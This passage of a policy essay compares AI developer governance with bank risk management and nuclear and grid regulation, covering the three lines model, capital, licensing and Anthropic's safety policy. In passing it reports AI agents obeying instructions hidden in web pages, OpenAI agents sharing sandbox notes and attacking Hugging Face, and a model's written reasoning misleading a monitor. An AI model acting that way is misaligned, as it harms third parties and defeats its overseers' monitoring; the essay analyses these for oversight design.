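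In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could protect talks between companies about testing and security, which carry the least legal risk. Legislation is the better way to limit the pace of development, since a law can bind every company and companies are generally allowed to lobby for one together. Amodei has proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of government intervention who warn that it could mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by applying the limits only to frontier developers.

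### Would a government-run project restore the sponsor's leverage?

Some people propose that a government develop frontier AI itself, as the United States developed the atomic bomb. The government would own the data centers, employ the researchers, and could halt a training run without worrying about investors. Domestic companies would no longer compete to build the most capable model.

Governments can restrain a race among companies at home, but the race between countries would remain because no authority has similar power over states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would encourage secrecy, leave less time to make AI safe, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

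In Armstrong and colleagues' equation, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% both for five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and for two national projects with an enmity of 1. A government that merged its companies into a national project would therefore make the world safer only if the remaining rivals did not become much more hostile to each other.

The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to think that a government in a race would be a cautious sponsor. In the 1940s, the US government's Hanford plutonium works in Washington State released radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The government could have slowed production, but it wanted the plutonium. Secrecy did not secure a lasting lead either. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and that similar leaks would keep rival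 AI projects close behind. Developers who put off safety work until just before they had powerful AI would then have very little time for it.

Countries might still choose restraint for selfish reasons. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races accepts more danger for a better chance of winning. The more uncertain the technology is, the less that chance improves when the country sacrifices safety. A moratorium could therefore suit both countries if cutting precautions gave them little advantage. The United States and China have made a small start by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

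A government can also try to gain leverage over private developers without replacing them. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes an executive order that sets up a voluntary program in which developers give federal agencies confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Department of Energy had power over the operator of Los Alamos because the operator couldn't run the laboratory without the department's contract. An AI company that builds its own data centers with investors' money doesn't depend on the government in this way, unless a law requires it to get permission to operate.

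## Do the risk rules of banks fit AI developers better?

Like AI developers, banks raise money from private investors and compete hard for customers, but a bank cannot open without a government's permission. In the United States, it needs a charter, as well as federal deposit insurance to attract ordinary savers. Regulators can attach conditions to both and, in the worst case, close the bank. Bank rules therefore address how to make a profit-seeking firm guard against losses that would fall partly on other people, a problem that laboratory rules mostly leave aside.

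### How banks control risk

Most large banks divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. The first line, which includes lenders and traders, runs the business and is responsible for the risks it takes. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) reports that the model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management helped cause. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted it.

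A chief risk officer leads the second line. Federal Reserve rules require the largest US banking groups to appoint one who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A chief executive who wants a profitable deal can still overrule the officer, but cannot easily hide the disagreement from the board.

Banks also check their own models, which in banking are quantitative methods for turning data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The main American guidance on this was for 15 years a letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to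 get things changed.

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide which small businesses should get loans. Independent experts examine its assumptions and data, normally before the bank uses it. If the bank urgently needs to start sooner, it should warn users of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The bank later compares predicted and actual defaults. If it wants to use the model for mortgages too, it should analyze that use separately. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, which helps managers see when several depend on the same doubtful assumption.

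This guidance is not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Applying the guidance to AI developers would therefore extend it to systems it does not yet cover even in banks.

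If these checks fail, the bank's capital absorbs the loss. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, the capital is gone, and the depositors or the fund that insures them must bear the remaining $4 million. International standards require the best-quality capital to equal at least 4.5% of a bank's assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. Riskier assets count for more, so a bank that takes more risk needs more capital.

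Supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest US banks year-round. Examiners can ask for records without first suspecting wrongdoing, and they settle most problems with the bank in private. If that fails, supervisors can take stronger measures. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank could still serve its customers, but it was held to that limit until June 2025 while its rivals were free to expand.

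### One release decision, line by line

Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines model and describes who would belong to each line. Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that can operate a customer's computer.

The product manager is in the first line. She consults databases of past AI incidents, orders evaluations and decides on safeguards. When tests show that the agent sometimes obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages, her team adds a filter, finds that it works, and proposes to launch. Her superiors share responsibility for the risk, up to a single executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against dividing responsibility at that level between executives, because each could leave the problem to the other.

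The second line consists of the company's lawyers and a risk team under a chief risk officer. The risk team helped write the testing procedure and now questions the results. It learns that the product team tested the filter only against attacks it already knew about. The chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee that the danger is greater than the product team reported.

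The internal auditors in the third line check whether the first two lines did their jobs. They interview staff, attend meetings and read records rather than repeat the tests, though they may hire outsiders to attack the agent. In this case they discover that the risk team saw only the results the product team chose to send, and they report this to the board's audit committee. Most of the committee's members do not work for the company and would otherwise depend on what its executives tell them. The board can then insist on a delay or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive.

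Schuett's sample organization chart puts even the head of alignment in the first line, with the other research teams. Someone who trains a model to be honest is managing a risk, so somebody else should check whether the training worked. He also advises companies not to assume that their existing safety, ethics and policy teams can serve as the second line, since those teams rarely consider risk management their job. At the time, he found no public sign that any leading AI company had adopted this structure. The large technology companies had internal auditors and risk teams, but these mostly dealt with risks to the business, such as lawsuits.

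Critics say that the model is costly and bureaucratic, that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first, and that the model creates a false sense of security. Schuett quotes the phrase "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He accepts that these shortcomings are real but thinks they depend mostly on how a company applies the model.

A second line also has less power than Berkeley Lab's safety office, which must agree before the most hazardous work can start. A chief risk officer who only advises can be overruled. AI developers could combine the two systems by letting the second line advise on ordinary releases and requiring its agreement for the most dangerous ones.

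### What Anthropic has instead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives some of these tasks to particular people, though it divides them differently from a bank.

| At a large US bank | Nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves decisions jointly with the chief executive |
| Board risk committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually receive the risk report after its approval |
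| Independent model validation | Criticism from staff, and outside review | Outside review is compulsory only in limited cases |
| Internal audit | Regular internal review, and a roughly annual outside check | The outside check covers procedure, not whether the risk is acceptable |
| Capital | None | The policy sets aside no money for harm to others |
| Government examiners | None | Outside reviewers have only the access Anthropic grants |

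The central document is the risk report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and their colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report, the criticisms and the decision.

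Sending the criticisms to the board is good practice because directors can see what the experts disagreed about. But the Responsible Scaling Officer has more roles than a bank's second line should have. The same person approves decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. An officer who has approved a release is badly placed to challenge it afterward.

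The trust provides some independence. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's securities filing that its founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

Without such a demand, outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the threshold for AI-accelerated research and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, but it relied on a forecast, so it is debatable whether any existing model makes a review compulsory.

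Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A bank could not count this review as independent validation, because Claude is the system under assessment. A model may well notice errors that people miss, however.

### What an outside reviewer found

Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum requirement for outside review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February risk report on automated research, along with an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. METR again read a private version for the August report.

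*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public text that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private text, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

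In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she read the public documents as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

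The difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. It mattered because the threshold allows only a yes or a no, and Anthropic chose the wording of a finding that could bring it new obligations. Banks face the same temptation when a loss or capital ratio is close to a limit, which is a reason to have someone else check the number.

METR could make its criticism because it had seen both versions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and did so extensively. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A bank has no comparable right to edit its examiners' conclusions. But those conclusions are normally confidential, so the public learned more from METR's redacted review than it usually does from a bank examination.

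METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. It can publish a disagreement, but it cannot order Anthropic to correct a report or delay a model. Anthropic also chose to give METR access, including the employee-level access that METR's reviewers received in October. No law required this, and the company could choose differently next time.

### Subpoenas and supervision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power to demand answers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an investigation that began in the summer. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The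 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, whereas a bank examiner checks whether a bank is sound even if nobody has broken a rule. Investigators also usually start after something has gone wrong, when the company's lawyers have good reason to disclose as little as possible. An examiner who visits every week can ask about a small problem before it becomes a legal case. Resident examiners at OpenAI might have asked about the June 27 alert two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

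Bank supervisors can also decide when a restriction should end. Wells Fargo had to convince the Federal Reserve that it had improved before the Fed would lift its restriction, which took more than seven years. By contrast, Anthropic will judge for itself when to end its pause in general releases, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November.

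In its policy, Anthropic favors something close to bank supervision. It says the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to use similar standards of evidence, so that developers cannot gain by working under the weakest ones. Bank regulators from many countries already agree on minimum standards through the Basel Committee, which has no legal power and relies on its members to write the standards into national law.

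### Does bank risk governance work?

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Companies cannot easily run controlled trials of their own structure, and each applies the model differently. There is some evidence about internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But a recent audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the actual risk.

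There is better evidence on the chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on how strong and independent their risk management was. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. High pay was a sign of influence, since a junior risk officer is unlikely to win an argument with a star trader. The score also depended on how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had experience in finance.

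The study measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next.

This suggests, but does not prove, that an influential risk officer helps. A board's caution might explain both why it pays its risk officer well and why the bank avoids dangerous loans. The study's statistical methods reduce this problem but do not remove it. Another limitation is that share prices measure danger to shareholders. A risk officer at an AI company could protect its investors very well and still neglect harm to outsiders who cannot make the company pay.

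JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss shows how all three lines can fail together. The unit that invested the bank's spare deposits had built up enormous bets on whether companies would default on their debts. In January the unit's estimated risk exceeded its limit. Within days the bank adopted a new model that cut the estimate by about half. An analyst in the unit itself had developed the model, his first of this kind.

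The bank's own inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 1.00 to 1.10, the formula should have given about 9.5% (0.10 ÷ 1.05) but gave about 4.8% (0.10 ÷ 2.10). The mistake made the market look half as volatile as it was. SR 11-7 had been in force since the previous April, but the bank's model reviewers still approved the model, knowing that the manual process was prone to error.

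Other warnings did reach managers. A US Senate investigation found that the unit exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. Managers often disputed the measure or raised the limit. Government examiners, dozens of whom were assigned to the bank, received reports of some breaches but did not follow them up. The unit lost at least $6.2 billion, and American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

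Yet the bank's depositors lost nothing, and JPMorgan still earned a record profit of about $21 billion that year. The three lines and the examiners failed, but the bank had enough money to absorb the loss. OpenAI's staff also saw an alert and let their work continue, but nothing similar protected Hugging Face from the result. An AI developer that copies the three lines model adopts the part of bank regulation that failed at JPMorgan, but not the part that limited the damage.

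### Banks and the four conditions

Bank rules can work even when the hazard spreads beyond the bank. In 2008, for example, losses on American home loans spread to European banks that had bought investments based on them. Supervisors therefore monitor what banks sell and hold for as long as the danger lasts, and an AI developer needs to do the same with the models it releases. The inventory is worth copying too. In 2026 Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of records, and a complete list of tests, contractors and records might have prevented that.

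Bank rules also assume that commercial pressure will be strong. In July 2007 Citigroup was still financing risky deals, and its chief executive, Chuck Prince, explained that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Regulators respond to this pressure by setting minimum capital requirements that also apply to a bank's domestic competitors, so a bank that meets them does not have to wonder whether those competitors have skipped them. A similar rule for AI would reduce the need for promises like Anthropic's, which depend on what competitors do.

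Banks have a great advantage in predicting their losses because small losses happen often. A bank with a trading business estimates its "value at risk", the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct estimate on about 2.5 days. Under the traditional international test, up to four such days are acceptable, while ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the bank's model is wrong. A correct model would have that many in only about 0.03% of years.

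AI developers can use the same method for common failures, such as jailbreaks that succeed or filters that block harmless requests, but not for catastrophes, because there are too few cases to count. Banks have this difficulty too. Before 2008, many of their models relied on data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide, so they badly underestimated the effects of such a fall. Under the model-risk guidance, each model should also have a clear purpose. A lending model estimates defaults, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose that reviewers could validate it against.

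A capital requirement is an artificial way to make the people who create a risk bear more of it. If the bank with $8 million of capital loses $5 million, its owners' share of the loss, *s*, is 1. Their share falls to two thirds if the bank loses $12 million, and to a tenth if it loses $80 million. The requirement therefore encourages caution about ordinary losses but much less about enormous ones. It also affects the owners more than the employees who take the risks, which is why regulators worry about traders' bonuses as well.

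AI developers have money that could serve the same purpose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares. If the law made developers pay for break-ins like those of 2026, that sum would cover a great many of them. Requiring developers to hold capital or buy insurance would ensure that smaller ones could pay too. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect sandboxes.

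The same rule would do little about a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system caused a million deaths and a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. The damages would be $10 trillion, and Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 1.3% of them. Even a developer with enough money could not undo the deaths in the way that a bank's capital can fully replace a depositor's savings.

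## Do the safety rules of power utilities fit AI developers better?

Compensation cannot undo a reactor accident, so the rules for nuclear power are mainly meant to prevent one. Many companies that run America's reactors answer to shareholders, as AI developers do, but none may start a reactor without permission from a government agency. Klyman and Piliero note in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that Sam Altman has suggested a similar agency for AI. They think the differences between nuclear technology and AI outweigh the similarities, but they mostly compare AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power station is a closer match to AI because it is also a commercial product that can harm strangers.

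### A license before operation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two licensing routes. Under the newer one, a single license covers both building and operating a plant. The company submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and the plant's likely response to various accidents. NRC staff check the analysis against the regulations, an independent expert committee gives its own opinion, and the public can take part in a hearing. The license also lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results needed to pass. The company may not operate the reactor until the commission has verified those results.

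AI developers could use the last part of this procedure. Before a training run, they would agree with a regulator on the tests the model must pass.

The rest of the procedure is harder to copy. The NRC can approve a standard reactor design for 15 years, and once it has, it can change the design only on narrow grounds. AI models change too often for that, but a regulator could instead license each finished model or the developer's way of working.

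Once a plant is running, at least two NRC inspectors work at the site full-time, much like the resident examiners at large banks. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT.

The government is now loosening this system. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the commission dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important parts into other procedures. The NRC cites 25 years of improving performance, but plants may have performed well partly because they expected inspections.

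The NRC also decided to phase out the mock terrorist attacks it runs at every plant every three years, a change that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticizes. Licensing hearings often took years, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that a new rule aims to finish most of them within about a year. The rule does not lower the standards applicants must meet.

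### How engineers estimate the chance of an accident

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains how engineers calculate the chance of a reactor accident from the failures of smaller parts. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the reactor's core, and list the events that could start it. They estimate how often each event happens and trace what follows. They use fault trees to diagram the combinations of failures that would disable a safety system.

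Suppose, using invented figures, a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years, or 0.01 times a year. Either of two backup pumps can then keep the core cool, but each fails 1 time in 100. The core is damaged only if the pipe breaks and both pumps fail. If the pumps fail independently, this happens 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician making the same servicing mistake on each. The chance that this shared cause disables both pumps when they are needed is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so the accident happens about 11 times as often as in the first calculation.

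| Assumption | How often the core suffers damage |
|---|---|
| The two pumps fail independently | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| A tenth of each pump's failures disable both | About once in 92,500 years |
| The same, with a third pump that has the same weakness | About once in 100,000 years |
| A flood that comes once in 1,000 years breaks the pipe and drowns every pump | About once in 1,000 years |

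A third pump would have reduced the first figure to once in 100 million years if the pumps had no shared weakness, but it makes almost no difference when they do. Analysts at the NRC therefore pay particular attention to problems that can disable several parts at once.

The method works best for reactors that engineers know well. Engineers can estimate how often a core might suffer damage with fairly little uncertainty because they understand the protective systems. They are less sure how much radioactive material would then escape, and least sure how many people it would harm, which depends partly on the wind. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) traces the safe operation of existing reactor designs to decades of work that included a great deal of trial and error.

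Unlike power utilities, AI developers don't have a stable design with decades of operating experience behind it. A company may replace a model within months, before anyone has seen enough of its rare failures to estimate how often they happen, and retraining can change how it fails. The failures are also often not independent, because attackers reuse jailbreaks and OpenAI's agents shared notes about their sandbox.

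Regulators can set numerical limits on risk when they trust the estimates. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite Britain, where regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They want AI companies to define similar limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds. But they advise companies to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A strict numerical limit can also tempt a company to produce a low estimate, as JPMorgan's trading loss suggests.

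Fault trees can still help with the ordinary equipment around a model, including sandboxes, monitors and shutdown controls. An engineer who draws one has to look for causes that would defeat several barriers at once. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of its monitors. A second monitor given the same reasoning might fail in the same way, so showing it only the model's actions would be safer.

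### How Fukushima failed while complying with the rules

A shared cause destroyed three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Without power, the cooling systems failed, and the cores of three reactors melted. As Verma and Williams point out, designers had chosen the height of the seawall and the location of the generators before construction began.

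In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company asked for further study and did not build new defenses. It told the regulator about the calculation only four days before the disaster.

The company had a license, and inspectors visited the plant. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the way Japan governed nuclear power encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", so serious problems could persist while everyone followed the formal procedures.

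An AI developer with a written safety policy could make the same mistake. It might run every required test and still set aside an employee's evidence of a danger that none of the tests covers. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document how they trade one risk off against another, and why. A deadline would also help. If Tokyo Electric had been required to send the calculation to its regulator at once and decide by a fixed date what to do about it, it could not have delayed so easily by asking for another study.

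### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators recognized the problem and closed off the leak. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators did not know about the earlier incident. They misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped.

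Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its teams combine permanent staff with experts from other operators. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can put great pressure on the managers. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO keeps its reports confidential, takes unresolved problems as far as the plant owner's board, and gives each plant a rating that affects its insurance. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the owner's chairman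 and president soon left.

Utilities accepted this treatment because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The title of Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, a former head of INPO, recalled that the industry had ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, losing billions of dollars. Soaring costs and weaker demand for power explain many of those cancellations, but the Three Mile Island accident made the industry's position much worse.

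The law also gives operators a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy private insurance, and all must contribute if a major accident anywhere costs more than that insurance covers. Reddy, in an essay on insurance for AI, argues that this gave every operator a strong incentive to monitor the others.

American reactors have become much more dependable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. The NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO's secrecy makes its contribution harder for outsiders to judge, though it also encourages plants to admit mistakes.

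New companies are less willing to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, but that culture developed among established operators that belong to INPO, so it is weak evidence about start-ups that have never run a reactor.

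### When one company's failure spreads

The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada shows what can happen when safety rules are voluntary and neighboring utilities depend on one another. On August 14, high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so the operators did not realize how serious the problem was. Electricity moved to other lines and overloaded them in turn, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power.

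The industry had rules meant to prevent this, and a US-Canadian inquiry found that FirstEnergy had broken several of them. But nobody could fine the company, because the rules were voluntary. Congress changed this in 2005, and since 2007 companies that break the rules have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The industry's reliability organization, now called NERC, writes the rules, and the federal energy regulator approves them. One central rule requires operators to run the grid so that losing any single major line or power station does not set off a chain of failures.

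A utility that trims fewer trees near its power lines saves money, but its neighbors share the resulting danger. Anthropic similarly argued that AI developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for the rest. NERC's rules are a good precedent here because they bind careful and careless companies alike. They are also easier to enforce than rules for AI would be, because an inspector can see an overgrown tree and engineers can simulate the loss of a power line before it happens.

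### Profit and safety after deregulation

For most of the twentieth century, American utilities had local monopolies. A state commission set prices that covered each utility's approved costs plus a return for its investors. If the commission approved $50 million of safety equipment, customers eventually paid for it and could not switch to a rival supplier. An AI developer that spends the same sum on safeguards has no guarantee of recovering it, and its customers can switch to a rival. But the pricing system also gave utilities less reason to avoid shutdowns when customers might end up paying for those too.

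In the late 1990s, many US states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at sold reactors with the change at unsold ones over the same period. For example, if the annual number of unsafe events fell by three at sold reactors and by one at unsold ones (invented figures), the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of two. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

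Hausman measured safety by fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and seemed to improve, although unsafe events were too rare for precise estimates. The reactors also produced more electricity.

In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the profit motive encouraged safety. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it shuts down. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $40 each, a shutdown costs $960,000 a day in lost sales and saves very little on fuel.

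The apparent improvement may be an artifact of the data. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in research on emergency shutdowns, including Hausman's. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give no sign that competition made reactors less safe and only weak evidence that it made them safer. Neither study could measure the chance of a catastrophe.

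The incentive Hausman describes is much weaker for AI developers. A reactor earns nothing while it is broken, but a model that helps a hacker may still work perfectly for everyone else. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training but could keep selling its existing models. Reactor owners also sold the same product from finished plants, so they were not racing to invent a more powerful one.

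Hausman warns that the result depends on a strict regulator able to close unsafe plants. The owner of a plant that is about to close may also skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. If an AI regulator could suspend a model after a serious safety failure, the developer would lose sales every day until it fixed the problem. A developer with little money left to lose would need closer supervision.

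### Utilities and the four conditions

Reactors meet the four conditions almost as well as laboratories do, and the grid meets most of them.

| Condition | Nuclear plant | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a place | Yes, though escaped radioactive material can travel | Only partly, since a failure can cross several states in minutes |
| Known beforehand | Mostly, though engineers can misjudge rare floods and earthquakes | Mostly, since engineers can simulate the loss of a line |
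| Borne by those who create it | Staff are at the site, and the owner can lose the plant | The utility at fault often loses power along with its neighbors |
| Someone can stop the work | The NRC can refuse a license or order a shutdown | Grid controllers can order utilities to cut supply |

Power utilities are therefore a worse match for AI developers than banks are in most respects. Their best methods depend on fixed sites and familiar machines. The fourth condition is different because it comes from legislation rather than from any physical property of uranium. The NRC can stop a reactor because Congress requires reactors to be licensed, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

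### Licensing compared with Anthropic's bill

Anthropic has proposed weaker rules than those for power utilities. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require model evaluators to have a license.

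Uncertainty about a model's danger counts against the developer under a licensing system, but against the government when it needs a court order. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe, and nobody can make the estimate more precise. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, and would probably fail. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and a 5% chance might not be enough. A biological attack could also take months to prepare, so the danger might not look imminent until it was too late to withdraw the model.

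Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and would change. In June, the company had publicly proposed compulsory independent tests for the largest models and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). The two proposals are compatible, but a power to block models achieves little if officials can seldom meet the conditions for using it. Another 2026 draft, in the House of Representatives, relies on published safety frameworks and outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

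There are good reasons to limit a regulator's power to refuse. Officials get blamed for accidents they allow but rarely for benefits they delay. The United States often burned coal where it did not build reactors, and the pollution killed people. Excessive caution about AI could similarly delay useful medicines or better defenses against hackers. If a regulator's power is broad, officials could also misuse it to punish a company they dislike.

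Congress could let a regulator hold back a hosted model for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion. To extend the hold, the regulator would need to show a court stronger evidence. Congress could also require developers to get permission before publishing the weights of the most capable models, because publication can't be undone.

### Could AI developers police one another?

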